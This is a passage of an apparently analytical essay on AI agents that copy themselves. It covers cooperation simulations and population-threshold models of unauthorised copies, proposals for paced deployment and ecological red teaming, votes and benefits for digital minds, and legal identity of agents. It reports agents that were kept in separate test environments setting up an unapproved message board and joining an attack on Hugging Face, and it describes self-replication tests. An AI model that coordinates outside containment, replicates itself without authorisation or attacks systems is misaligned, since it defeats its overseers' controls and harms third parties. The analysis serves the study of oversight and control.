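Mistakes weakened cooperation. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggressive agents did better in all 12 combinations that started from equal numbers. When aggressive agents also started in the majority, they won 52% to 77% of runs. In most of these cases, that was no higher than their starting share, so selection had largely stopped working against them but wasn't helping them much.

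Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the method of selection might explain why his results differ from those of Willis and colleagues. Anonymity seems at least as likely an explanation. His agents played one partner at a time and could punish that partner for cheating, while a player in a group of 64 could only punish everyone at once. If anonymity is the cause, cheap copying would do the most damage where many agents anonymously share a resource, such as a website that thousands of them visit at the same time.

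Both simulations leave out much of what real agents do. The models wrote fixed strategies in advance, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. Users or the simulation determined what was copied, so neither included agents that copy themselves.

### Programs that learn to copy themselves

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied programs that control their own copying, although these programs are far simpler than language models. They started with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes, which they ran as machine code. In each round, every program got 24 units of energy and a random partner. Each instruction used one unit, and a program with more energy than its partner ran faster. A program reproduced by writing its own code over its partner's, which takes at least 11 bytes of code. No program could do this at first, but mutation and chance produced some that could.

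One instruction let a program steal energy from its partner, but 20% of what it took was lost. Stealing therefore benefited the thief but left the pair with less energy overall, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Programs that copied themselves mostly evolved not to steal, even though they met at random and couldn't remember earlier partners. Stealing slowed both programs down, and a thief often ran out of energy before it finished copying itself. Programs that didn't steal built up reserves, ran faster in later rounds and could overwrite a thief while it was still at work.

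Thieves persisted, making up about a fifth of the population on average in one set of runs, and their share changed little whether a thief kept 25% or 95% of what it took. When some places received much more energy than others, programs that met only their neighbours did much better than populations that mixed freely, which stayed simple and poor.

A simpler model in the same paper suggests that the timing of reproduction can decide the outcome. When two agents interact and their energy afterward determines which one reproduces, defectors take over, because they can use the energy they just stole to make copies. Cooperators take over if the agents' energy before the interaction determines it instead. A rule that kept agents from immediately using new earnings to copy themselves might also favor cooperators, but nobody has tested that with realistic agents.

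"Cooperation" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. A program counts as cooperative if it doesn't steal energy, even if it then copies itself over its partner, erasing it. The experiment didn't test theft in which the thief gains everything the victim loses, as when someone steals money.

### How bees and bodies police reproduction

Animals offer better evidence that policing can sustain cooperation among individuals that could reproduce on their own. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares half her genes with her own son and a quarter with a son of the queen. She shares only about 15% with another worker's son, because the queen mates with ten or more males, which makes most workers half-sisters. A worker would therefore gain by laying eggs herself and also by stopping other workers from laying theirs.

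In 1989, the biologists Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers remove nearly all the eggs that other workers lay, while sparing many more of the queen's. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. Because workers' eggs almost never survive, most workers lay none and raise the queen's offspring instead. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers later compared ten species of bees and wasps and found that fewer workers laid eggs where this policing was more effective. More workers tried to reproduce in the species whose workers were most closely related.

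A human body is an even closer parallel to a lineage of copies. Its roughly 30 trillion cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so their relatedness is close to 1, and Hamilton's rule predicts that they will cooperate. The body still controls how they multiply. Most cells divide only when other cells signal them to, many destroy themselves when their DNA is damaged, and the immune system kills some of those that escape these controls. The controls are necessary because copying introduces errors, and a mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours will outnumber them. Even with these controls, cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide. Agents that start as identical copies would also need controls on copying if some could change later.

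But bees and bodies evolved their controls over millions of years, because colonies and animals that policed themselves well left more descendants. Agents have no such history, so somebody would have to design their policing. Who does the policing would also matter. Worker bees remove each other's eggs because they benefit, but copies that share a goal might gain more by ignoring each other's violations.

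Shulman proposed a way around this for treaties between rival superorganisms. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any inspector could raise the alarm independently. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets. The teams would also regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting what they had learned. These teams would protect the superorganisms from each other, but people would be safe only if some inspectors worked for them.

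## Can a population of agents become unsafe when each agent alone is safe?

Developers mostly test agents one at a time or in small groups, but a large population can do things its members never do alone. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) describes a harmless case in which 1,000 agents had to choose between two meaningless options and drifted towards the same one, although nobody rewarded them for agreeing.

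A large authorised population can produce unauthorised copies faster than existing ones disappear, and copies that would die out in a small group might multiply in a large one. Both conclusions come from mathematical models, not from observed populations of escaped agents.

### A steady supply of new copies

If defenders remove unauthorised copies fast enough that each leaves only 0.5 successors on average, a group of 100 shrinks to an average of 50 in the next generation and 25 in the one after. One copy and all its descendants total 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents on average, and the chance that any remain after ten generations is below one in a thousand.

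Now suppose that there are 10,000 authorised agents, and that 0.1% of them produce an unauthorised copy in each generation. That adds 10 new copies every time:

unauthorised copies next generation = 0.5 × unauthorised copies now + 10

The number settles at 20, where 10 arriving copies replace the 10 that disappear. Mathematicians call this a branching process with immigration. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) shows more generally that if each member leaves m successors on average, and m is below 1, then s newcomers per generation lead to an average population of s / (1 − m). The number varies randomly around this average, mostly between 10 and 30 in the example if the copies arrive and multiply independently.

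The average population rises steeply as m, the average number of successors each copy leaves, approaches 1. With 10 newcomers per generation, it is 100 when m is 0.9 and 1,000 when m is 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the population grows without limit.

Even at 0.5, the population can keep growing if the supply of authorised agents keeps growing. In the next table, the number of authorised agents doubles every generation and everything else stays the same.

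| Generation | Authorised agents | New unauthorised copies | All unauthorised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 80 | 108 |
| 6 | 640,000 | 320 | 427 |
| 8 | 2.56 million | 1,280 | 1,707 |
| 10 | 10.24 million | 5,120 | 6,827 |

After the first few generations, the number of unauthorised copies also doubles each time, even though each of their lineages is dying out. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that unauthorised copies can increase without limit in this way, even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average.

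A developer that tracked only the percentage of unauthorised copies would miss their growth, because they fall from 0.2% to 0.07% of the authorised population while their number grows more than 300-fold. To hold the number at 20, the rate at which authorised agents produce unauthorised copies would have to halve every generation, reaching about one in a million after ten generations. If growth stopped because all the chips were in use, the share would return to 0.2%, or 66,000 unauthorised copies for 33 million authorised agents.

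Tests of individual agents could also easily miss the source of unauthorised copies, because only one authorised agent in a thousand makes such a copy in any generation.

### A population that grows only when it is large

In the supply example, a copy leaves 0.5 successors on average, regardless of how many other copies exist. Crawley and Tanaka ask what happens if agents get better at adding to their numbers as the group grows. In their model, published in October 2026, a population of N unauthorised agents repeatedly tries to add more, and loses agents when their funding runs out or somebody shuts them down.

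They begin with agents that work alone:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

Here τ is the average length of an attempt, q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the share of the population that disappears during each interval of length τ.

Suppose κ is 0.5, μ is 0.1 and q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 succeed and add 50 new ones, while 100 disappear, so the population shrinks by 5%. With 10,000 agents, these numbers are all ten times as large, so the population still shrinks by 5%. It grows only if q is above μ/κ, which is 0.2. So whether the population grows depends on how capable each agent is, not on how many there are.

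Crawley and Tanaka then let all N agents work together on a single attempt. If it succeeds, every agent adds κ new ones on average. The equation becomes

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

where p(N) is the chance that a group of N agents succeeds. The population still needs a success rate above μ/κ in order to grow, but now it can reach that rate by being larger. The model uses this formula for the success rate:

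p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

In this formula, p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much adding agents helps. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked case, groups of 16 succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035, and the population needs a success rate of 20% to grow. Doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The table also uses the values of κ and μ from the example above.

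| Agents | Chance of success | Expected additions per interval | Losses per interval | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 5% | 10% | −5% |
| 64 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 10% | −2.9% |
| 256 | 18.3% | 9.2% | 10% | −0.8% |
| 463 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 10% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 14.1% | 10% | +4.1% |

The population threshold is the value of N at which additions equal losses:

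threshold = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β) = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^28.6 ≈ 463

A developer that tested this model with 16 agents would see the group shrink and might conclude that the model is safe, but a thousand agents of the same kind would be expected to multiply.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. The effect is strong if a population shrinks whenever it falls below a certain size, for example because its members can no longer find mates. It is weak if larger numbers only speed up the population's growth. In 1932, W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone in water poisoned with colloidal silver.

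The formula for p(N) comes from treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Looking one step further means trying every option that follows from each earlier choice, so the work multiplies. Crawley and Tanaka assume that N agents do N times the work of one, and that each further step solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved. To look one step further, the group therefore has to double if there are two options at each point, or grow tenfold if there are ten.

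Small changes in these numbers change the threshold a lot. If groups of 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90, so a better model could make a previously safe population size unsafe. If defenders removed 15% of the agents per interval instead of 10%, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 21,000. If they removed half, no population could grow, because even an attempt that always succeeded would add only as many agents as the defenders removed.

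The equation describes averages, so the threshold is also less sharp than it appears. A group of 400 is below the threshold but has about a 20% chance of succeeding in the next interval. If it succeeds, it gains 200 agents, loses 40 and ends up with 560, which is above the threshold. A group of 500 has nearly an 80% chance of failing and dropping to 450.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the mix of AI models, tools and budgets is the same at every population size. That is doubtful for agents that take whatever computing power they can get. Many new agents might run smaller models on weaker machines, which would lower the average success rate and raise the threshold. Selection would have the opposite effect, because the agents best at adding others would become more common.

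The model also assumes that resources never run out. In the example, a very large population would succeed almost every time and grow by 40% per interval forever, but real agents would eventually run short of computing power. This shortage probably affects how large the population gets more than whether there is a threshold, unless the most easily obtained computing power runs out before the population reaches 463.

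Losses also stay at 10% per interval, however large the population is. Thousands of unauthorised agents are presumably easier to notice than a dozen, so the loss rate might rise as the population grows. That would raise the threshold or remove it. But defenders with a fixed number of staff might remove a smaller share of a large population.

Finally, N agents may not do N times the useful work of one. They can duplicate each other's work or spend their time reading messages. Crawley and Tanaka calculate what happens in three such cases, with the other numbers unchanged.

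| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | Above 463 |
| More slowly, as N^0.72 | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | Above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between 761 and 2,610 |

In the last case, a population that got past 761 would stop growing at about 2,610. With a bottleneck, there is no threshold if β is below about 0.026, because no group, however large, would succeed often enough.

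### Do larger groups keep getting better?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly help to solve more problems faster. He finds that on harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop. This gives reason to doubt large effects, but it doesn't refute the model, which already assumes very modest gains. In the worked case, a group must grow 29-fold to raise its success rate from 10% to 20%. Naam's finding would be an objection to the model if the gains stopped before the threshold.

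Tanaka's own research group has found that larger groups of agents can do worse. In its Flag Game, each agent sees part of a national flag, and the agents have to agree on the country. The best group size was 16, according to Bug's Croatian report *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. This may be less of a problem in a search, because only one agent has to find something that works and the others can check it without first having to agree. But agents that share a wrong idea could still waste most of their effort on it.

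Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software kept rising as the number of agents grew to 1,024. Published results on computer security only go up to 16 agents. OpenAI reported its GPT-5.6 Sol model's scores on a security benchmark with 1, 4 and 16 agents, at five settings for how long the model reasons. Fitting the formula to the scores at each setting gives values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers from the worked case, these values give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to 88.

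Even this range is too precise, because each fit uses only three points and many other curves would fit them equally well. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents can add to their own numbers. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and don't claim that any present population is near a threshold.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small models completed many steps of replication in Anthropic's simplified tests and stronger models completed all of them. Critics cited in *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) deny that this shows self-replication. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), full escape by AI agents was still hypothetical in October 2026.

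### Agents that were supposed to work separately

The N in the model counts agents that work together. If a developer ran 10,000 agents in groups of 16, and the groups could not communicate with each other, each group would have the success rate of 16 agents, and the total would hardly matter. Keeping agents apart could therefore be as useful as limiting their number, as long as they stay apart.

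In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what he and two other outside researchers found. OpenAI was running the agents in separate environments, but one agent set up a message board the company had not approved. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. Over the week the researchers studied, about 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

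Crawley and Tanaka count recruits like these as additions, because a population can grow by drawing in agents that are already running as well as by starting new ones. Recruitment can be very fast, since somebody else has already paid for the agents and their chips. The incident shows that a group far larger than 16 can form without its developer intending it, though it doesn't show that success rises with the number of agents in the way their formula requires.

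### Enlarging populations in measured steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing". A developer would start with a small population in a controlled environment and enlarge it gradually, measuring at each size how often the agents succeed at the tasks needed to add more agents. It would also estimate how many agents each success could support and how quickly defenders would shut them down. It would then calculate the threshold from these figures and keep the populations it deploys below it. Since better models lower the threshold, the developer would have to repeat the process for every new generation of models.

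Crawley and Tanaka call the testing part of their proposal "ecological red teaming". Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Earlier studies have done this with groups of a fixed size, but Crawley and Tanaka want tests of whether the group could grow.

Measuring such small gains would be expensive. In the worked case, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate from 10% to about 12%. A developer would need around 1,700 runs at each size for that gap to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. If each run took an hour and each agent-hour cost $22.50, as in Anthropic's safety experiment, the comparison would cost about $1.8 million. Going straight from 16 agents to 256 would produce a much clearer difference, so around 140 runs at each size would be enough, at a cost of about $860,000. But pacing is supposed to avoid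 such large steps, because one of them could push the population past its threshold.

A developer that tested only up to 256 agents would still have to extrapolate its results to a larger deployment. OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, over 600 times as many as in its published security results. Pacing would also not limit people who run open models on their own chips, unless they chose to follow it.

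A safe size would also have to allow for new arrivals. Suppose that authorised agents keep producing unauthorised copies, as in the first example, and that these copies find each other and work together, as in the second. In the worked case, an unauthorised population below the threshold of 463 has a net loss of at most about 2.4 agents per interval, so a supply of three per interval would eventually carry it past the threshold. If 10,000 authorised agents supplied 10 per interval, the unauthorised population would pass the threshold in about 56 intervals. After that, cutting off the supply would no longer be enough to make it shrink.

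## What happens to votes and public benefits when voters and claimants can be copied?

Limits on population size would protect people from agents that break the rules. But even legal, well-behaved copies can cause problems through their numbers if each new one has a right to a vote or a public benefit. Democracies allocate both per person, and until now nobody could increase the population quickly.

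Shulman and Bostrom argue that cheap copying brings three widely accepted principles into conflict:

- Political equality gives every person one vote of equal weight.
- Non-discriminatory benefits mean that the state doesn't favor one kind of person over another.
- Reproductive liberty lets people decide for themselves how many offspring to have.

A state could keep all three principles without strict contradiction, but an equal benefit could then fall below what a human needs to live, and whoever made the most copies would control the government, including its decisions about taxes and property. To avoid this, the state would have to treat digital minds worse than humans who have no greater claim, or restrict copying in a way that would violate reproductive liberty if applied to humans.

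The argument assumes that some AI agents have a claim to equal treatment, for example because they are conscious. In this section, a digital mind is an agent with such a claim. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. If no agent ever has such a claim, states can refuse agents votes and benefits without wronging anyone.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo asking which right to take away from a sentient machine, the right to copy itself or the right to take part in democracy. In Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018), he called this the Copy or Vote Paradox and concluded that the law could not accommodate artificial people without a complete overhaul. He also thought the debate was premature, because AI was at least a century away from matching all of human cognition.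 That forecast now looks too confident, because the median participant in Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey saw an even chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2050.

### A fixed fund with more claimants

Suppose a fund pays out $10 trillion a year in equal shares. With 8 billion humans, each gets $1,250. If 92 billion digital minds join, each claimant gets $100, and the humans' combined share falls from $10 trillion to $800 billion. Paying everyone $1,250 each would cost $125 trillion, about as much as the world economy now produces in a year. If recent hardware trends continued, the world's chips could run 92 billion agents by early 2032.

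A person can't live on $100 a year, but a digital mind that costs $10 a year to run could live on it comfortably.

The fund might grow, because digital minds also produce things that the state can tax. In the earlier wage example, however, the number of agents grew so much faster than output that a fund taking a fixed share of output would pay each agent a fifth as much as before. By then, the agents' own wages would leave nothing to tax.

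Shulman and Bostrom also consider dividing the money according to how much good it does. If $10 supports a person for a day or a digital mind for a year, nearly all the money would go to digital minds.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people consider this unfair to those who aren't disabled. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more.

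This works in the example for a while. If each human needs $1,000 a year and each digital mind needs $10, the 100 billion claimants together need $8.92 trillion a year, which the fund can afford. After paying the humans, it could support up to 200 billion digital minds. But if their number grew as fast as the hardware limit, it would rise from 92 billion to 200 billion in about five months. The state would then have to leave some claimants' needs unmet or restrict copying.

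The critique also points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to support than people. At $22.50 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's safety experiment, $1,250 would run one agent for less than two and a half days, while the same money would support a person for much longer.

Another criticism is that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the claims of individuals with the claims of a group. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list fast reproduction as one way to qualify. But copying a mind doesn't make any single copy more efficient. Ninety-two billion minds can have an enormous combined claim even if each mind's claim is no larger than a human's. This criticism is correct, and it weakens the case for giving digital minds priority when resources are scarce. It doesn't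 affect the fall from $1,250 to $100, which depends only on the number of claimants.

### The price of a majority

A group could match 100 million human voters by running 100 million copies of one agent that shares its views. At $1,000 per copy per year, this would cost $100 billion a year. At $10 per copy, it would cost $1 billion, a small fraction of the roughly $15 billion spent on the 2024 US federal elections.

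The bill also depends on how long a copy must exist before it can vote.

| Running cost per copy | Copies run for one day | For one year | For 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22.50 an hour (Anthropic's experiment) | $54 billion | $20 trillion | $355 trillion |
| $1,000 a year | $274 million | $100 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| $10 a year | $2.7 million | $1 billion | $18 billion |

At the price in Anthropic's experiment, buying a majority this way would be extremely expensive. It would also take more than half of the world's capacity to run frontier models at the end of 2027, even by Epoch AI's high estimate of that capacity. But the group wouldn't need frontier models if smaller models also qualified to vote.

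The cost could be much lower than the table shows. A group that trails by one percentage point needs only about a million extra votes. Copies that worked between elections could also earn enough to cover their cost.

Buying human votes is harder than copying voters, partly because the ballot is secret, so a bribed voter can take the money and vote for someone else. Someone making copies can test how the original would vote before copying it. If two parties both did this, humans would decide an election only when the parties had nearly equal numbers of copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once minds that reliably support any cause can be mass-produced, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

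### Keeping votes and benefits for humans

Excluding digital minds would solve both problems. Shulman and Bostrom consider several justifications for doing so. Humans might be entitled to a larger share because they hold more power, or a species might be allowed to favor its own members, as states favor their citizens over poorer foreigners. People might also owe more to members of their own communities. But someone's AI assistant may belong to that person's community more than a stranger on the other side of the world does. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people once used similar arguments to defend oppressing other humans.

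They propose testing any such arrangement against two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both concern moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake.

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence.

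The first principle implies that a faithful simulation of a human brain would have the same moral status as a human if it had the same experiences. The second implies that a copy would have the same moral status as its original, even if it was made in a minute.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the first principle is badly named. Somebody who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny digital minds any rights, because on their view a digital mind would not have the same experiences as a biological one. This is a fair criticism of the name, and it also shows that the principle can't settle whether an agent has a claim to equal treatment.

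Equal status also does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that might go to a younger patient rather than an older one of equal status, because the younger patient would benefit for longer. A state would need a reason of this kind to exclude digital minds, and the fact that they are not human does not qualify.

The blog post *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds the political objection that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small percentage of the population it governs. A state that let a company mass-produce digital minds on its territory could soon be in that position. In the fund example, humans are only 8% of the population.

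Denying digital minds the vote while protecting them from abuse could exclude them more completely than the same policy excludes children and foreign residents. Children grow up to become voters, and most foreign residents are citizens of another country, but a digital mind that every state excluded would never have a vote anywhere. The objection is therefore serious if digital minds have a claim to political rights, although a state could also meet it by preventing the excluded majority from being created.

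A state could reserve a fixed share of resources for humans instead of excluding digital minds from benefits altogether. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that 0.01% might be enough to make humans at least 90% as well off as if they had everything, because an economy of digital minds could be extremely rich. For 0.01% of the economy to pay 8 billion people $1,250 each a year, annual output would have to be about 800 times today's.

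### Dividing or weighting votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their voting power with them. If an agent with one vote made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. Making 100 million copies would therefore add nothing to a party's total. The same rule could apply to benefits. If an agent and its copies shared one payment of $1,250, it could keep 125 of them running at $10 each.

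It is hard to decide how an agent and its copies should split a vote. Suppose an agent makes one copy and gives it half of its vote, and the copy then makes another and splits its half. The original now has half a vote and the two copies have a quarter each, although all three may be equally capable and have the same interests. Dividing the vote equally among the whole lineage would avoid this, but the original would then lose influence because of a copy it never chose to make.

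The rule would also need to cover what happens to a copy's voting power when it stops running. If that power returned to the lineage, the other members could gain influence by shutting down copies that disagreed with them. If it disappeared, a lineage of short-lived copies would gradually lose its vote.

Developers might also get around the rule by training a new agent with the same opinions and presenting it as an original. Someone would have to decide how different an agent must be to count as a new voter, a question that also arises when courts assign liability.

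Human children get a full vote without reducing their parents' votes. Treating copies differently is defensible if they are numerous, quick to make and likely to vote like the original, but less so as they develop views of their own. After ten years of separate experience, a copy might disagree with its original about everything and still have only a thousandth of a vote.

Another option is to weight votes by speed, as Hanson suggested in *The Age of Em*. A mind that runs at ten times human speed lives through 40 years between elections held four years apart, so it arguably has more at stake. Speed-weighting would also stop people from gaining votes by running many slow, cheap copies. However, one mind at 50 times human speed would have the same voting power as 50 minds at human speed and cost about as much, so rich owners could still buy votes by paying for speed instead of copies.

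A state could also give humans and digital minds separate blocs of seats in parliament. Copying could not then reduce the humans' share of seats, but one lineage of copies could still take over the digital bloc by outnumbering every other lineage.

If each copy costs $10 a year, making copies wait 18 years to vote, as human children do, would raise the price of 100 million votes from $1 billion to $18 billion. That might deter a party that wants to win the next election, but not a patient lineage whose copies earn enough to cover their own costs. The wait would also be hard on a mind that runs at 50 times human speed, which would experience 900 years before its first vote.

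### A baby every few minutes

Limiting copying would let a state keep equal votes and equal benefits for everyone who already exists. If the benefit fund grew by 3% a year, for example, the number of claimants could grow by 3% a year without reducing anyone's payment. At that rate, a group of one million digital voters would take about 156 years to reach 100 million.

Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits would be discriminatory by imagining that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. At one baby every five minutes, a single parent would have about 105,000 children a year. If one person in 100,000 did this, they would add roughly 8 billion children a year, about as many people as are alive today. Any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would probably restrict the rate of reproduction, perhaps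 with permits or bonds. They also expect that if humans could duplicate themselves as adults, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by creating the most clones.

If people would accept such rules for themselves, they can apply similar rules to digital minds without treating them as inferior. The limit would depend on how quickly someone can create new claimants or voters, and would apply to any human who gained that ability.

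This is a good argument, but how a society would act is not always how it should act, and governments have a bad record of controlling reproduction. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), which Calo cites in support of a right to procreate, the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the state to sterilise some repeat offenders but spared others, such as embezzlers. A limit on how fast anyone may reproduce is easier to defend than a rule that takes the ability away from a selected group, so the thought experiment does not support a ban that applies only to digital minds.

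The example of the babies also fits benefits better than votes, because babies need support for years. A copied agent may start work immediately and never claim anything, so a state worried only about its welfare budget could let self-supporting copies multiply. The example of the adult clones covers votes, because even a self-supporting copy can help change an election result.

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, gives another reason to prefer limits on copying to exclusion. He distinguishes beings that exist from beings that will exist only if somebody creates them, and argues that nobody should create beings expected to harm the interests of existing persons. Denying a vote to an existing mind may wrong it, but preventing a copy leaves no copy to be wronged. A limit still burdens an agent that wants offspring, as it would a human.

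*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that a state can protect only so many minds from abuse, and that protecting a digital mind may be expensive even when copying it is not. It suggests that early laws might concentrate on preventing the creation of digital minds altogether. Such laws would go much further than the limits in the thought experiment, although they would burden developers rather than any existing digital mind.

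No limit on copying would prevent every illegal copy, so a state would also have to decide how to treat the ones that were made. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that illegal copies might have less political power than similar minds created legally, which would reduce the incentive to make them. They hold that this is compatible with equal moral status. However, it would penalise the copies for something their creator did. Many countries once denied inheritance rights to children born outside marriage, and later abandoned the practice as unfair to the children. Penalising the creator instead would avoid that problem, provided the creator could be found.

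Timing matters too. If digital minds became a majority of voters before a limit was in place, introducing one would require their consent.

### Voters with designed opinions

All these proposals treat a digital mind as a new kind of citizen whose rights need some adjustment. A commentator on Bostrom and Shulman's propositions argues that this doesn't go far enough, because ideas such as rights and consent developed among creatures whose wants nobody designed. The commentator imagines that a Senate campaign trains agents to argue for its candidate online, and that they keep posting after he loses. Banning them from the platform might hurt them more than it would hurt a person, since posting is all they were made to want. The commentator thinks it matters less whether they have a right to free speech than that somebody gave them goals other people don't want them to achieve.

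The objection applies even more clearly to voting. An election is supposed to show what voters want, but if a company chose its agents' preferences, their votes would show what the company wanted. Limiting the number of copies would not solve this, because the company could design a thousand different agents that all support the same party. A state would need rules about who may shape a voter's opinions, and how.

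Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the same power could be used to create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve protections for humans and animals. They ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to agree to this arrangement, since many people would object to engineering a child's loyalties. They answer that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes to chance. That is a reasonable defence of choosing preferences, but humans could trust such a majority only as far as they trusted the people who designed it.

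## When agents copy themselves, who counts as one agent before the law?

A state that divides one vote among an agent and its copies has to know which agents belong together. Fees per agent, limits on numbers and fines for causing harm raise the same problem, because they mean little until somebody decides what counts as one agent.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a shipping company runs one agent to fill in customs forms. The agent makes nine copies of itself to do the same work. Two of those copies then make five copies each and instruct them to schedule warehouse deliveries. The company now runs 20 agents, all on the same model. If the government charged $100 a year per agent, the bill would depend on what the government counted as one agent.

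| Unit | Number | Fee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | $100 | Many other customers run the same model |
| Instance | 20 | $2,000 | An instance may last only a few minutes |
| Lineage | 1 | $100 | Members can come to have different goals |
| Group with shared goals | 2, if each team shares a goal | $200 | Nobody can observe goals directly |

Some plants are just as hard to count. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grow from one root system. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025), an essay on individuality in AI systems, notes that cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, so each is in a sense a separate tree. In another sense, the whole grove is a single organism. Kulveit also asks whether a clone planted elsewhere would still be part of Pando, and whether a branch grafted on from a different aspen would become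 part of it. A copy on another company's servers is like the distant clone, and a subagent that runs on a different developer's model is like the graft.

Rules on copying may need to count agents differently for different purposes, much as people might count Pando, an aspen grove with a single root system. A logger would count its trunks, while a botanist studying a root disease would count one organism.

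The model is the easiest unit to identify, because it stays the same until somebody retrains it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats two deployments of the same weights as one identity at this level, even if they behave differently. This approach would suit a recall of a model with a dangerous flaw, but it would be a poor basis for punishment, because a penalty for one customer's fraudulent agent would also fall on customers whose agents had done nothing wrong.

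Instances use the chips and electricity, so a limit on computing power could reasonably count them. But an instance may end before anyone discovers the harm it did. It is also hard to prove that an instance is the only one running, since anyone who holds the files can run them twice. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the instance to particular hardware.

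A lineage can outlast all its early members, so an agent could not escape a debt by copying itself and shutting down. But common ancestry doesn't guarantee common aims, as the customs and warehouse agents show. Agents can also be closely connected without common ancestry. Kulveit thinks somebody with enough data could probably recreate an AI's character fairly well by retraining a different model. The new agent would behave much like the old one without inheriting any of its weights.

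Grouping agents by their goals would separate the customs team from the warehouse team, and it could put agents from different developers together if they share a goal. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can influence what agents do only if it groups them this way.

### Which human, and which agent?

Arbel and colleagues (2026) divide the identification of AIs into two problems. Thin identity connects an act to the human behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity picks out the agent that acted, a program or group of programs that pursues a stable, coherent set of goals.

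Even thin identity is difficult to establish at present. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, so a record of a key's use may not show which agent used it. People who fear being sued also have a reason to obscure their connection to their agents. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

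Identifying the person behind an agent isn't always enough, because that person may be bankrupt, dead or in another country, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could punish only Walmart, it could not deter the employee, who knew about the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. Users also can't review every decision an agent makes, since the point of having an agent is to avoid that work. So the law should also be able to penalise the agent, for example by taking away money or computing power it needs for its goals.

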